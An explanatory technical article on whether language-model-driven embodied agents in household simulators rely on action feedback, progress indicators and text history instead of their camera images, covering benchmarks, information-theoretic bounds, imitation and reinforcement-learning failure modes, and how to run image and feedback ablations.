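# Reliance on action feedback and progress indicators over vision in embodied agents

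## What an embodied agent is told and shown at each step

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space, such as a household robot or a character in a simulated kitchen. In many recent agents, a language model chooses the actions. If the agent has a camera, the model is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text. Most such agents work in a closed loop, which means they receive new information after each action and can change their plan. This information includes a picture and text, which often overlap in content. An agent can therefore finish a long task while making little use of its camera, and we cannot detect this from its success rate alone.

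*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent is instructed to drink a mug of coffee, then wash the mug and put it away. If the mug is clean, the agent can find it, put it in the coffee machine, switch the machine on and off, and drink. If the mug is dirty, the agent has to wash it first, and if the sink is full of other things, it has to clear the sink before that. The instruction is the same in every case, so the agent can only find out which case it is in from the information it receives during the task.

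At each step in this setup, the model receives two images, one from before its last action and one from after. It also receives a numbered history of its attempted actions, each marked "Success" or "Failure", along with its plan from the previous turn and its own notes. The prompt also includes information that does not depend on what has happened so far: the objects in the scene, the available verbs, and rules, such as the tap not running while there is food in the sink. The model then writes a complete plan, but the simulator carries out only the first action.

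### Six inputs and one policy

Other agents receive a different mix. The inputs fall under six heads, and many agents lack one or more of them.

| Symbol | Input | Example from the coffee task |
|---|---|---|
| g | Instruction | Drink a coffee, then wash and store the mug |
| Iₜ | Visual observation: the current camera image | A mug with a brown stain |
| fₜ | Action feedback: a message about the last action | "PICKUP Mug Success" |
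| pₜ | Progress indicator: any signal of how far the task has gone | Mug found, coffee not yet made |
| hₜ | Interaction history: earlier actions, feedback and observations that remain in the input | The numbered list of attempts so far |
| Mₜ | Admissible-action list: the actions the environment will accept at this step | "Put mug in sink", "open cabinet" |

The agent's policy is the rule that turns these inputs into a choice. It assigns a probability to each possible action aₜ at step t:

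π(aₜ | g, Iₜ, fₜ, pₜ, hₜ, Mₜ)

If an agent lacks one of the six inputs, the symbol for that input is omitted. Published notations often merge some of the inputs. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026), which studies agents in a text game, defines the input as the task, a window of history, the current observation and the list of admissible actions, so any feedback is part of the observation. *EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also includes any feedback from the environment in the observation. Merging inputs is harmless for most purposes, but it makes it hard to ask whether a choice came from the image or from the feedback message shown with it.

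### The simulator and the benchmarks

Much of the evidence on that question comes from the AI2-THOR simulator and a family of related benchmarks. *AI2-THOR* (2017) describes the simulator as a set of near photo-realistic indoor scenes built on a commercial game engine. Its original collection has 120 hand-modelled rooms containing objects with different states, such as a microwave that can be open or closed and a plate that can be clean or dirty. After every action, the simulator returns a camera image and metadata giving the position and state of every object and whether the action worked. Researchers usually withhold the metadata from the agent, because a simple heuristic could use it to solve most tasks. Action feedback is a small part of the metadata that they let the agent see.

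*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of household tasks in those 120 rooms. It pairs 25,743 English instructions with 8,055 expert demonstrations, which average 50 steps each. The agent has only a first-person view and selects an object by marking its pixels in the image. Twelve of the rooms never appear in training and serve as unseen environments.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned ALFRED scenes into text games with six types of task. It has 3,553 games for training, 140 for testing in familiar rooms and 134 for testing in unfamiliar ones. Instead of an image, the agent reads a template sentence that begins, for example, "On table 1, you see a mug 1". **Results from the text version therefore bear on vision only by analogy**, because an agent that ignores a sentence would not necessarily ignore a photograph. ALFWorld can also run in the visual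 simulator. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses that version and gives its agent first-person images, so an ALFWorld score means little unless one knows which version produced it.

It also matters whether the agent had an admissible-action list. In ALFWorld, this list changes with the state of the room. Chen and Chen point out that the option to take a bowl from a cabinet appears only when the bowl is there, so the list reveals where the bowl is. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses ALFWorld both with and without this list. Without it, the prompt gives only general patterns such as "take (object) from (receptacle)", which are the same whatever the cabinet contains.

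*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,128 tasks in four environments. EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat use high-level skills such as "find an apple", while EB-Navigation and EB-Manipulation use small movements of the body or of a robot arm. The difference matters for any question about vision because a skill like "find an apple" does much of the looking for the agent. In October 2026, Gu and colleagues reached 68.3% success on EB-ALFRED and 68.0% on EB-Habitat with an agent that reuses experience from earlier tasks. The formal policy in EmbodiedBench depends on the instruction and a history of images and actions, with no term for feedback, but the benchmark's agent does read textual feedback. It is instructed to reflect on that feedback before it plans.

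### How much the feedback contains

Action feedback comes in three levels. At the lowest, the agent gets none. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents the current image, the instruction and up to twenty turns of their own earlier dialogue. An agent that has just pressed a lamp switch has to look at the next image to see whether the lamp is on. The agents get no success messages because each episode ends with their report on the state of the task, and they could write a correct report by repeating those messages. The prompt in *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026) similarly asks the model to judge its previous action from the current observation, and to flag when its next action is a repair.

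The middle grade is a bare report of success or failure. An agent that receives "PICKUP Egg Failure" can infer that it is not holding the egg, but it still has to work out why. The egg may be out of view, or the agent's hand may be full. ALFWorld's feedback is slightly vaguer. It confirms in a sentence that a mug was put down, but returns "Nothing happens" both for failed actions and for actions that changed nothing. Prompts sometimes resolve this ambiguity. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) includes a standing instruction that "Nothing happens" means the action was invalid and the agent should try something else.

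The most detailed feedback gives a reason for the failure. In the detailed version of AsgardBench's feedback, an agent that tries to wash a mug too early reads "Mug must be in the SinkBasin to clean." From this message the agent can infer that the action failed, that the mug is somewhere else, and where to put it. An agent without a camera could try an action, read the message and follow it. EB-ALFRED also supplies possible reasons for failure. This information is easy to provide in a simulator. According to AI2-THOR's documentation page *environment state*, every action returns a success flag and, if the action failed, an explanation. The same page adds that a failed action leaves the environment unchanged, so an AI2-THOR agent that receives a failure message can also conclude that its action changed nothing.

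A success message means only that the action ran, not that it was useful. For example, picking up a dirty mug and opening an empty cabinet both count as successes.

### Where a progress indicator comes from

A progress indicator covers more than one action, and its reliability depends on what produces it. The environment can produce it by comparing the true state of the room with the goal, as ALFRED does to score agents. The task of putting a hot potato slice on the counter has four conditions, and an agent that slices the potato and moves a slice to the counter without heating it meets two of them. That count would be a progress indicator if the agent saw it during the task, and it would be as accurate as the simulator's record of the room.

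An agent may instead keep its own record of progress. In AsgardBench the model keeps a list headed "Things to Remember", which resembles a checklist of completed and remaining steps in the examples from Claude, Qwen and Llama models. The model writes these notes before its next action runs and reads them afterwards, so a note that assumes success is false if the action fails. A count kept by the simulator cannot go wrong in this way. The prompt includes a warning about this error, which is that an agent about to put something down should not write that it is currently holding it.

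Some agents add a fact to their notes only when there is evidence for it. The agent of Gu and colleagues keeps a "Task State" and records an intended outcome as achieved only after checking it against later observations. Without such evidence, it treats the outcome as unverified rather than failed. The record in Albinhassan and colleagues' system includes an action's effects only after the action has succeeded. These precautions are sensible, but they make the notes depend on the feedback. If every tick on a checklist follows from a success message, the checklist provides no independent evidence that the messages are correct.

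Some indicators don't fit neatly under either origin. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a planning agent calls a second model to control the robot's movements. As it runs, the second model outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the current subtask is complete, and a monitor uses that number to decide whether to continue, move on or replan. Like a simulator's count, the number comes from outside the planner, but it is a learned estimate that can be wrong, and it covers only the current subtask. A planner that uses it may still be relying on vision indirectly, through the second model's camera.

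Learned estimates of progress are older than language-model agents. Shridhar and colleagues trained their first ALFRED agents to predict the fraction of the demonstration that had elapsed and the fraction of subgoals completed. An agent could partly learn to predict the elapsed fraction by counting its steps, without using vision.

### Four claims about reliance

Statements that an agent "uses" or "relies on" a signal can mean at least four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

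- **The signal is available.** It is in the agent's input and carries information about the relevant fact. One can establish this by inspecting the input. A stain in the image is available even to an agent that never takes any notice of it.
- **The signal is sufficient for the task.** Some policy could complete the task from this signal, together with the instruction and the agent's memory of its own actions. This is a property of the task, and a hand-written script can demonstrate it without any language model.
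- **The agent benefits from the signal.** Its success rate is higher with the signal than without it. The usual test is an ablation, which removes one input and measures the change in performance.
- **The agent's choice changes when the signal changes.** With everything else fixed, replacing fₜ by a different message f′ₜ changes the probabilities in π. The usual test is a counterfactual edit, a change to one input that should change the correct action.

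Even if text is sufficient for a set of tasks, a particular agent may still look at the image and act on it. An agent may also have been using the image even if removing it doesn't hurt performance, provided the feedback contained the same facts and the agent could rely on that instead. In that case, removing the feedback alone might also leave performance unchanged, and only removing both would show that the agent depended on either.

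An agent can also respond to a signal without benefiting from it. Tupini and colleagues describe how GPT-4o mistook a reflection for flames and concluded that a pan was on fire. That agent was clearly using its image, and would have done better without it. Reliance on the image can also vary from step to step. In the coffee task, the image may matter only when the dirty mug comes into view, so editing the image at another step could have no effect even if the whole outcome depends on vision.

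### Shortcut or reliable sensor

Reliance on text can be appropriate, but it becomes a shortcut when the agent follows a rule that works on the training or test tasks because of some regularity and fails once that regularity breaks. For example, the rule "After the mug is in hand, go to the coffee machine" works for every clean mug. With a dirty mug, the agent receives the same success message and goes to the same machine. The message is accurate, but it does not indicate whether the mug is clean, which determines what the agent should do next.

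Tupini and colleagues report that appliances such as microwaves can look nearly the same on and off in AI2-THOR's images. They also found that sliced bread looked so much like a whole loaf that they had to nudge the slices apart, and that a saltshaker in the agent's grip could be mistaken for one on the table. In their prompt, they instruct the model to treat the feedback as ground truth on whether an action succeeded, and an agent is right to believe it over an ambiguous image. Sometimes the image is wrong. The experiments in *CausGround* (2026) use VirtualHome, another household simulator, and the researchers had to correct rendered images that contradicted the true state of the scene.

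Relying on a text signal is sensible only if the signal contains the fact that the choice depends on and remains accurate where the agent will work. Simulators are likely to mislead on the second condition, because their failure reports come from the same program that moves the objects, and a robot in a real kitchen has no such program. It does have sensors in its joints and gripper, and Chen and colleagues model the feedback in one of their experiments on signals of this kind. A gripper can detect that it has closed on something, but it is unlikely to detect that the mug is dirty. It may also miss a silent failure, in which an action has no effect and the feedback does not indicate this.

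Tupini and colleagues, who built a strict benchmark, note that real systems may legitimately use richer inputs than it allows. Chen and Chen, who also build strict tests, warn against dismissing agents whose use of the action list is harmless in deployment. A warehouse robot can safely use a list of permitted actions if its control software always publishes an accurate one, but relying on such a list would be a problem for a home robot because nobody compiles one for it.

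## Why feedback and progress text can displace the image

An agent may make little use of its camera for three reasons. The text may already contain everything it needs to choose the next action. Its vision may be too poor for the image to help. Or it may have learned to ignore the image because acting on the text worked well enough in training. The first problem calls for a task that requires vision, the second for a better vision system, and the third for different training.

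As long as the text is sufficient, removing the image will hardly change success in any of the three, so it does not distinguish them. They behave differently when the text omits the deciding fact, for example when only the image shows that the mug is dirty.

| Explanation | Action when only the image shows the dirt | Answer to a direct question about the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Need not look | Washes the mug | Correct |
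| Cannot see well enough | Often carries on as if the mug were clean | Often wrong |
| Has learned not to look | Carries on as if the mug were clean | Correct |

According to Chen and Chen, an agent given ALFWorld's list of admissible actions can solve the tasks without looking, by searching in a fixed order and using what the list reveals about each receptacle. *Agent-ScanKit* (2025) describes something closer to learned neglect in agents that operate a computer or phone screen. It masked the object that the agent was supposed to click. Some fine-tuned agents still produced coordinates matching the object's original position, while others responded to the gap by trying the search box. The agents in this comparison all derive from Qwen vision-language models, so the difference probably comes from their later training.

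These explanations can also combine. If a microwave looks almost the same on or off, an agent gains little during training from using the image to check it, and it may keep ignoring the image even if it later gets a better camera.

### Seeing a detail without using it

The direct question in the table is an imperfect test because a model may make little use of the image when answering questions too. Researchers therefore also examine what the model represents internally. Zhang (2026, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*) blurred the part of an image that each question was about and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, the probabilities hardly changed on 40% to 97% of the samples.

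Zhang then used 83 of these samples to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the output of each model's vision encoder, the component that converts the image into numbers. The probes distinguished blurred images from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but blurring changed the models' most likely answer on only 2% to 11% of the samples. Zhang concludes that the encoder's output reflects the blur, but the language part of the model doesn't use that information.

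This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Zhang chose the 83 samples because one of the models, Qwen3-VL, was insensitive on them, which partly explains that model's low rate of changed answers, though the other five models had low rates too. Detecting a blur is also much easier than knowing what the blurred object was. And the models were generally sensitive to the image. When Zhang blurred all of it, Qwen3-VL's probabilities stayed stable on only 6% of samples.

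In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested whether a model's answer changes when the visual detail that determines it changes. They used 197 pairs of pictures, each with a normal picture and a copy edited to change a familiar number, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly on 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the normal picture correctly, it gave the same answer for the edited one.

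The researchers trained probes to read the count from each layer of the model. When the model wrongly gave the familiar number, the probes could read the correct number at some middle layer about 50% of the time in the 3B model and 63% in the 7B model. So in roughly half of these failures, the model seems to have perceived the correct number but not used it. In the rest, the model may have failed to perceive it, or the probes may have missed it. Fine-tuning on such pairs raised the 3B model's accuracy on one subset from 11.6% to 65.2%, which suggests that training has a large effect on whether a model uses what it sees.

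Both experiments use single questions, where the model can rely on its expectations about ostriches instead of the image. An embodied agent can also rely on the feedback and history printed next to the image.

### How much the image can save in training

Much of these models' training consists of predicting the correct next action. The usual measure of error is log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the correct action, expressed in bits. The loss is one bit if the model gives the correct action a probability of 50%, and zero if it gives 100%.

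Let a be the correct action and T all the text the agent has at that step, including feedback, progress notes, history and any action list. Let s be the part of the image that matters, so that anyone who knows s and T would learn nothing more about a from the rest of the picture. H(s|T) is the conditional entropy of s, the average uncertainty about it that remains after reading the text. The best possible predictor without the image has a loss of H(a|T), and the best possible predictor with it has a loss of H(a|T,s). The image can therefore save

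H(a|T) − H(a|T,s) = H(s|T) − H(s|T,a) ≤ H(s|T)

The equality holds because both sides measure the information that a and s share once T is known, which is symmetric. The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. **So the image can lower the loss by at most the uncertainty that the text leaves about the relevant part of the image.** If the text states that the mug is dirty, even a sharp image can't lower the loss. If the text omits this and one mug in ten is dirty, the image can lower the loss by up to 0.47 bits at the step where the mug's state matters. If one in a hundred is dirty, the limit is 0.08 bits.

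In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derived this bound for the reverse problem, in which vision-language-action models often neglect the instruction. These models take camera images and an instruction and produce robot movements. If v is the image and ℓ the instruction, using the instruction can reduce the loss by at most H(ℓ|v). They argue that H(ℓ|v) is small in most robot datasets because one demonstration pairs many frames with a single instruction, and a frame is often enough to infer the instruction. If a drawer is in view, the instruction is probably to open or close it. When H(ℓ|v) is at most a small ε, a policy that uses only the image can achieve a loss within ε of the best policy that uses both.

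The bound alone does not imply that a model will ignore the less informative input. To reach that conclusion, Xu and colleagues assume that training from a random starting point favours the simpler policy, which uses one input instead of two. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. An agent might also learn to use the image from other training in which the image mattered more.

### Robot policies that neglect the instruction

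Experiments on robot policies fit the argument. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three policies without instructions on LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks they were trained on. On average, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time, down from 97.1% with instructions, and π0.5 still succeeded 51.7% of the time, down from 96.9%. π0 fell from 94.2% to 18.5%.

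The exception was LIBERO-Goal, a group of tasks in which the scene is always the same and only the instruction indicates what to do. There, all three policies fell to about 10% or below. This matches the bound's prediction that a policy comes to depend on the instruction where the image cannot substitute for it.

Fang and colleagues then kept the scenes and gave the robots new but feasible instructions. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the old training task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. In one group of tasks, when the researchers removed the old task's object from the scene, average success on the new instructions doubled from 20% to 40%. At least some of the failures therefore occurred because a familiar object was present, not because the robots could not do the new task.

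Xu and colleagues report a similar collapse on LIBERO-PRO, a variant that swaps the positions of objects or names a different object in the instruction. OpenVLA and π0 scored zero under both changes.

Text doesn't always displace vision, since these robots relied on the image, which nearly determined the text in training. In a household agent with detailed feedback, the text may nearly determine the relevant part of the image, and the same argument then predicts that the agent will rely on the text. For an agent trained on embodied tasks, one could estimate H(s|T) from the training data. For a general-purpose model that is only prompted to control a robot, the relevant data includes everything from its earlier training, and the quantity is hard even to define.

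### A twenty-step task

Information that reduces the training loss only slightly can still decide whether a task succeeds. Suppose that a task takes 20 steps and the text determines the correct action at 19 of them. At the remaining step, the correct action depends on whether a mug is clean or dirty, which are equally likely, and only the image shows which it is. Using the image reduces the loss by one bit at that step, or 0.05 bits per step averaged over the task. An agent that can't see the image but is otherwise perfect would have to guess at that step, and would choose the wrong action half the time.

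Without feedback, the agent guesses at the branch and succeeds 50% of the time, so a difference of 0.05 bits in the training loss means that it fails in half of all episodes.

If the environment reports a wrong choice and leaves everything else unchanged, the blind agent tries the other branch, so it always succeeds. It needs one extra step half the time, which averages to 0.5 extra steps.

But feedback replaces vision only when the wrong choice produces an error. If the environment accepts the wrong choice as a valid action, as the coffee machine does with a dirty mug, the blind agent's success rate falls back to 50%.

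With three such steps, each independent of the others, the gap between the cases widens.

| | One image-dependent step | Three image-dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving from the image | 0.05 bits per step | 0.15 bits per step |
| Blind agent, no feedback | 50% success | 12.5% success |
| Blind agent, errors reported, retries allowed | 100% success, 0.5 extra steps | 100% success, 1.5 extra steps |
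| Blind agent, wrong choices accepted | 50% success | 12.5% success |

Limiting the number of actions changes the third row. If an episode with three image-dependent steps must end after 20 actions, the blind agent cannot retry and succeeds only 12.5% of the time. With 21 actions, it can make one mistake and still finish, so it succeeds 50% of the time. With 22, it succeeds 87.5% of the time. A benchmark with a generous limit may therefore fail to detect blindness that would show up under a strict one.

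Guessing also leads to more failed attempts as the number of options grows. If a mug is equally likely to be in any of ten open cabinets, an agent that sees the mug can go straight to it, while a blind agent that tries to pick it up at each cabinet in turn makes 4.5 failed attempts on average. Because the blind agent still finds the mug eventually, searching for objects is a poor test of vision unless the score includes the number of actions.

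### Copying earlier actions

The bound compares ideal predictors, but actual training can go wrong in other ways. The oldest evidence comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to predict what an expert did in recorded demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained with the dashboard in view can predict braking from the light. It does well on the recordings but drives badly, because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. A model trained without the dashboard in view has to predict braking from its cause, such as a pedestrian in the road.

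The researchers reproduced this effect by adding the previous action to the input in several control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the model given the previous action predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The model given the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

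In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) trace much of this to models repeating the expert's last action. Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light and then driving off. A model that always repeats the previous action would match the recording at every moment except when the light turns green, but if it were driving the car, it would never leave the light.

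Wen and colleagues expect this problem when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the model can recover the previous action from its input. In six simulated control tasks, they measured how predictable each action was from the nine before it. The imitators' actions were more predictable than the experts' in all six. On the humanoid task, the prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the imitator. Imitators tended to perform worse the more their predictability exceeded the expert's. Some simulated cheetahs never moved from their resting position.

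A language-model agent with an interaction history always meets the second condition, since its input lists its earlier actions. The first condition needs some adjustment because household agents rarely repeat an action many times. Their actions do often come in a regular order, though, and an agent that has just picked up a mug in a coffee task is probably about to go to the coffee machine. The equivalent of the copycat rule is therefore to continue the usual sequence, which is correct at most steps but fails at the few where the room differs from the usual one.

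Imitation may also teach an agent to ignore feedback. If the expert demonstrations contain no failed actions, every feedback message in the training data reports success. An input that never varies cannot lower the loss, and the agent gets no practice in reading failure messages. In such an agent, the action history and the instruction, rather than feedback, would displace the image, and the agent might repeat a failed action indefinitely.

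*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) points out that researchers have so far needed a different remedy for each case, apart from the labor-intensive option of asking an expert for corrections while the agent runs. It also describes a case in which more data would not help. A small network learns the difference between a human operator's action and the action a base model proposed, and it receives the proposal as an input. Since the proposal is part of the quantity the network has to predict, the network can get that part exactly right by copying it.

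### Rewards that do not require looking

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task itself, and training makes the actions from its better attempts more likely. This might correct any neglect of the image, since an agent that needs to look and doesn't will receive less reward. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides some support for this. It found that in simulated body-control tasks, attention moved towards whichever input affected the reward most.

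The correction works only if blindness lowers the agent's reward. In the twenty-step task with reported errors, a blind agent succeeds every time, so a reward for success does not favor using the image. Many training methods also discount later rewards slightly. With a typical discount of 1% per step, blindness would reduce this agent's reward by half a percent.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general way in which reinforcement learning can weaken an agent's response to its input. The researchers trained language-model agents on tasks such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid. The agents wrote out their reasoning before each action. During training, this reasoning stayed varied but became less specific to the problem, which the researchers call template collapse.

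They describe it by splitting the variety of the reasoning Z into two parts, where X is everything the model reads before it reasons:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z|X), which developers commonly monitor, measures how much the reasoning varies across attempts at the same problem. I(X;Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which problem it belongs to. In template collapse, I(X;Z) falls while H(Z|X) stays high. To estimate I(X;Z), Wang and colleagues compute the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning under each problem in a batch, then check whether the right problem gives the highest probability. With 64 problems, reasoning that ignored its input would match the right one 1.6% of the time. In their runs, this measure declined well before the success rate did.

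One proposed explanation is based on how these agents are trained. The agent attempts the same problem several times, and training compares the reward of each attempt with the average for that problem. If all attempts earn the same reward, the comparison doesn't show how to change the model. Other terms in the training objective still apply, such as one that keeps the model close to its original version and one that rewards variety. These terms push the model in the same way whatever the problem is, so over many updates they can make its responses to different inputs more alike.

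To test this, the researchers sorted Sokoban problems by how much the reward varied between attempts, then trained a separate agent on each quarter of the problems.

| Training problems | Success | Dependence of reasoning on input |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

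Dependence on the input falls steadily, as the explanation predicts. Success also falls, though the bottom two quarters are nearly equal. The researchers' remedy, training mainly on problems with high reward variance, also worked for a small VLM. On FrozenLake, it raised the model's peak success from 19.5% to 79.0% with images and from 16.0% to 69.5% with text.

The similar gains suggest that the problem isn't specific to vision. X includes the instruction, the history and all observations, so an agent with complete template collapse would ignore feedback as well as images. Template collapse alone cannot explain an agent that reads feedback carefully and neglects the image. It also doesn't quite match the agents Chen and Chen tested, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on ALFWorld. Those agents mostly ignored reports of failed actions but responded to the room descriptions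 and the action list.

Reward variance helps predict when reinforcement learning would teach an agent to look. In the twenty-step task with retries, all attempts succeed, so the variance is zero. If the environment instead accepts wrong choices, about half the attempts in any given scene fail, which gives the highest variance possible for a success-or-failure reward. Training then favours the branch that fits that scene, and the agent can tell scenes apart only by looking. On this account, agents learn to use vision best when mistakes cannot be undone, but Wang and colleagues did not run this comparison.

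### Long histories and detailed instructions

Even an agent that learned to use images might use them less as a task goes on, because its text accumulates. *AtlasVA* (2026) observes that most current agents use each image for only one step and remember earlier steps as text. By step 30, such an agent has one current image and at least 30 lines of text about what it has done. The image seems likely to receive a shrinking share of the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word.

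The closest measurements only partly support this idea. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the average attention that models give to each token (a small unit of input) in text and in other inputs. In the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an average text token received 33 times as much attention as an average image token. But there were so many image tokens that the image as a whole still received 54% of the attention.

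Wu and colleagues also repeated the non-text part of the input five or ten times without adding any information. In an audio model, the ratio in favour of text rose from 1.2 to 6.7 and then 8.7. Models for time series and graphs showed the same trend. They did not repeat images in this way. They also lengthened the non-text input, whereas an agent's history mostly lengthens the text. The result applies more directly to an agent that stores many nearly identical camera frames, because each frame, including the current one, may then count for less.

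Attention is also an unreliable measure of how much a model uses an input. When Wu and colleagues grouped test questions by how strongly attention favoured text, removing the image hurt accuracy most in the group where text was most favoured, lowering it from 30% to 10%. In the group where text was least favoured, accuracy rose from 15% to 20% without the image. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models attend too little to images when images matter most. It also shows that a model can depend heavily on an image whose tokens each receive very little attention.

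Token counts can also support opposite predictions. Fang and colleagues suggest that robot policies may neglect language because they receive only a few dozen text tokens but hundreds or thousands of image tokens. Wu and colleagues suggest that large numbers of redundant image tokens lead models to rely more on the text. What each input added in training seems to be a better predictor of which input is neglected than the token count, at least for the robot policies.

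Detailed instructions may also compete with the image. If an agent receives each step as it becomes due, the instruction also indicates progress, and the agent might be able to follow the text without using the image. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, come closest to testing this. They trained agents on 20 household tasks in a simple grid world, with instructions at several levels of detail. A program with access to the true state of the world updated the instruction as the agent progressed. A detailed instruction might be to soak the rag if the agent is holding it and it is still dry, while a coarse one covers cleaning a whole shoe or more.

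Agents trained on coarse instructions relied mainly on vision. When the researchers removed the instructions, success fell by 36.3 percentage points for agents trained on detailed instructions and by 20.0 points for those trained on coarse ones. The coarse-trained agents did hardly better with only the overall goal (15.6% success) than with no language at all (12.8%).

Huang and colleagues explain this with the same idea as the information bound, that a coarse instruction adds less information to the image because it is easier to guess from the image. They trained a separate model to predict the instruction from what the agent saw, and its loss was 0.078 for detailed instructions, 0.063 for medium ones and 0.047 for coarse ones. Agents trained on coarse instructions could also follow detailed ones, but agents trained on detailed instructions did poorly with coarse ones, as one would expect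 if they had learned to depend on step-by-step guidance.

This is compatible with the idea that detailed steps displace the image, but doesn't establish it. The main experiments remove the language but never the image. An agent told to soak the rag still has to find the sink, and it may depend completely on both inputs. Testing whether detailed instructions reduce the use of vision would require removing the image from agents trained on detailed instructions and from agents trained on coarse ones, then comparing how much their performance drops.

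## Removing the image or the feedback and measuring the loss

An ablation's result depends on what replaces the removed input, what other information stays in the prompt, and whether researchers retrain the agent.

### How to run an ablation

1. **Choose the input.** It should be a single signal. Removing a whole interaction history, for example, can remove actions, feedback and old images at once.
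2. **Choose a replacement.** Researchers can leave an image out, send a blank one, or send one from another episode. Leaving it out changes the form of the prompt. A blank image keeps the form but looks unlike anything the agent normally receives. An image from another episode looks normal but shows the wrong scene, so it can mislead the agent as well as deprive it of information.
3. **Hold everything else fixed.** Both versions need the same tasks, starting states, model settings and step limit. The prompt should stay the same too, although an instruction to describe the image makes no sense without one.
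4. **Run full episodes.** An agent may recover from a small error, or the error may ruin the rest of the task. Checking its next action against a recording would miss both.
5. **Report success, steps and invalid actions.** In the twenty-step task above, the blind agent that could retry always succeeded, so only the extra steps and failed attempts would reveal its blindness.

Small differences may be due to chance. If an agent succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its success rate is √(p(1−p)/n). With 108 tasks and a success rate near 50%, that is 4.8 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such rates is 6.8 points. Using the same tasks in both conditions usually reduces the error, but a difference of three or four points on a benchmark of this size is still weak evidence.

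### When the difference misleads

An agent may score lower without the image because the replacement disrupted it, not because it had been using what the image showed. Given a black image, for example, an agent might act as if the room were dark and look for a light switch. Trying two replacements helps to detect this problem. If the agent does much worse with a blank image than with no image, the blank image itself is probably causing some of the loss.

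An unchanged score after the image is removed can also mislead, because the remaining text may describe the scene. AsgardBench's prompt lists the objects in the room, so an agent without a camera is still told that there is a mug to find. Feedback that repeats information from the image can hide the loss in the same way.

Removing the image from a trained agent's input shows how much that agent depends on it, while training a new agent without images shows how well an agent can learn to manage with the other inputs. The drop in performance will often be smaller for the new agent, because it may learn to extract from the text what the original took from the image.

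Researchers had already found that models could answer many questions about pictures without being given the pictures. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) extended this kind of test to agents that move through simulated buildings. Thomason and colleagues took published models for three benchmarks, replaced the image, the language or both with zeros, and trained each version separately.

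In one benchmark, the agent follows written directions through photographs of real homes. In homes absent from training, the full model succeeded 19.6% of the time and the model without vision succeeded 22.1% of the time. A third model had neither images nor directions. Its only inputs were its previous action and which moves were available, but it succeeded 17.1% of the time, slightly more than a hand-written rule that walked a few steps in a random direction (16.3%).

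These figures depend on the training method, so they don't show that vision is useless in unfamiliar homes. The agents had always followed the expert's route during training. When Thomason and colleagues let them follow their own choices instead, the full model scored 21.8% in unfamiliar homes and the model without vision scored 13.9%. The researchers suggest that the extra exploration helped the full model connect the images with the directions. The result of an ablation with retraining may therefore change if either the task or the training method changes.

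### Household skills and small movements

For EmbodiedBench, Yang and colleagues tested two models with and without images in all four environments. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Environment | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, no images | GPT-4o-mini, images | GPT-4o-mini, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 56.3 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| EB-Habitat | 59.0 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
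| EB-Navigation | 57.7 | 17.4 | 32.8 | 8.3 |
| EB-Manipulation | 28.9 | 16.2 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Removing the image made little difference to GPT-4o's scores in the two environments with high-level skills. Each environment has 300 tasks, so changes of two or three points could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini scored 7.3 points higher without images in EB-ALFRED, a gain of about two standard errors, and the images may have hurt its performance.

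The averages hide one large loss. On the 50 long tasks in EB-Habitat, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 64% to 36% without images. The robot can navigate only to furniture and other places that hold objects, so it often has to visit several before it finds what it needs. Without images, an agent would have to search by trial and error and could easily exceed the 30-step limit on a long task. This is a plausible explanation for the drop, but the success rates alone can't confirm it.

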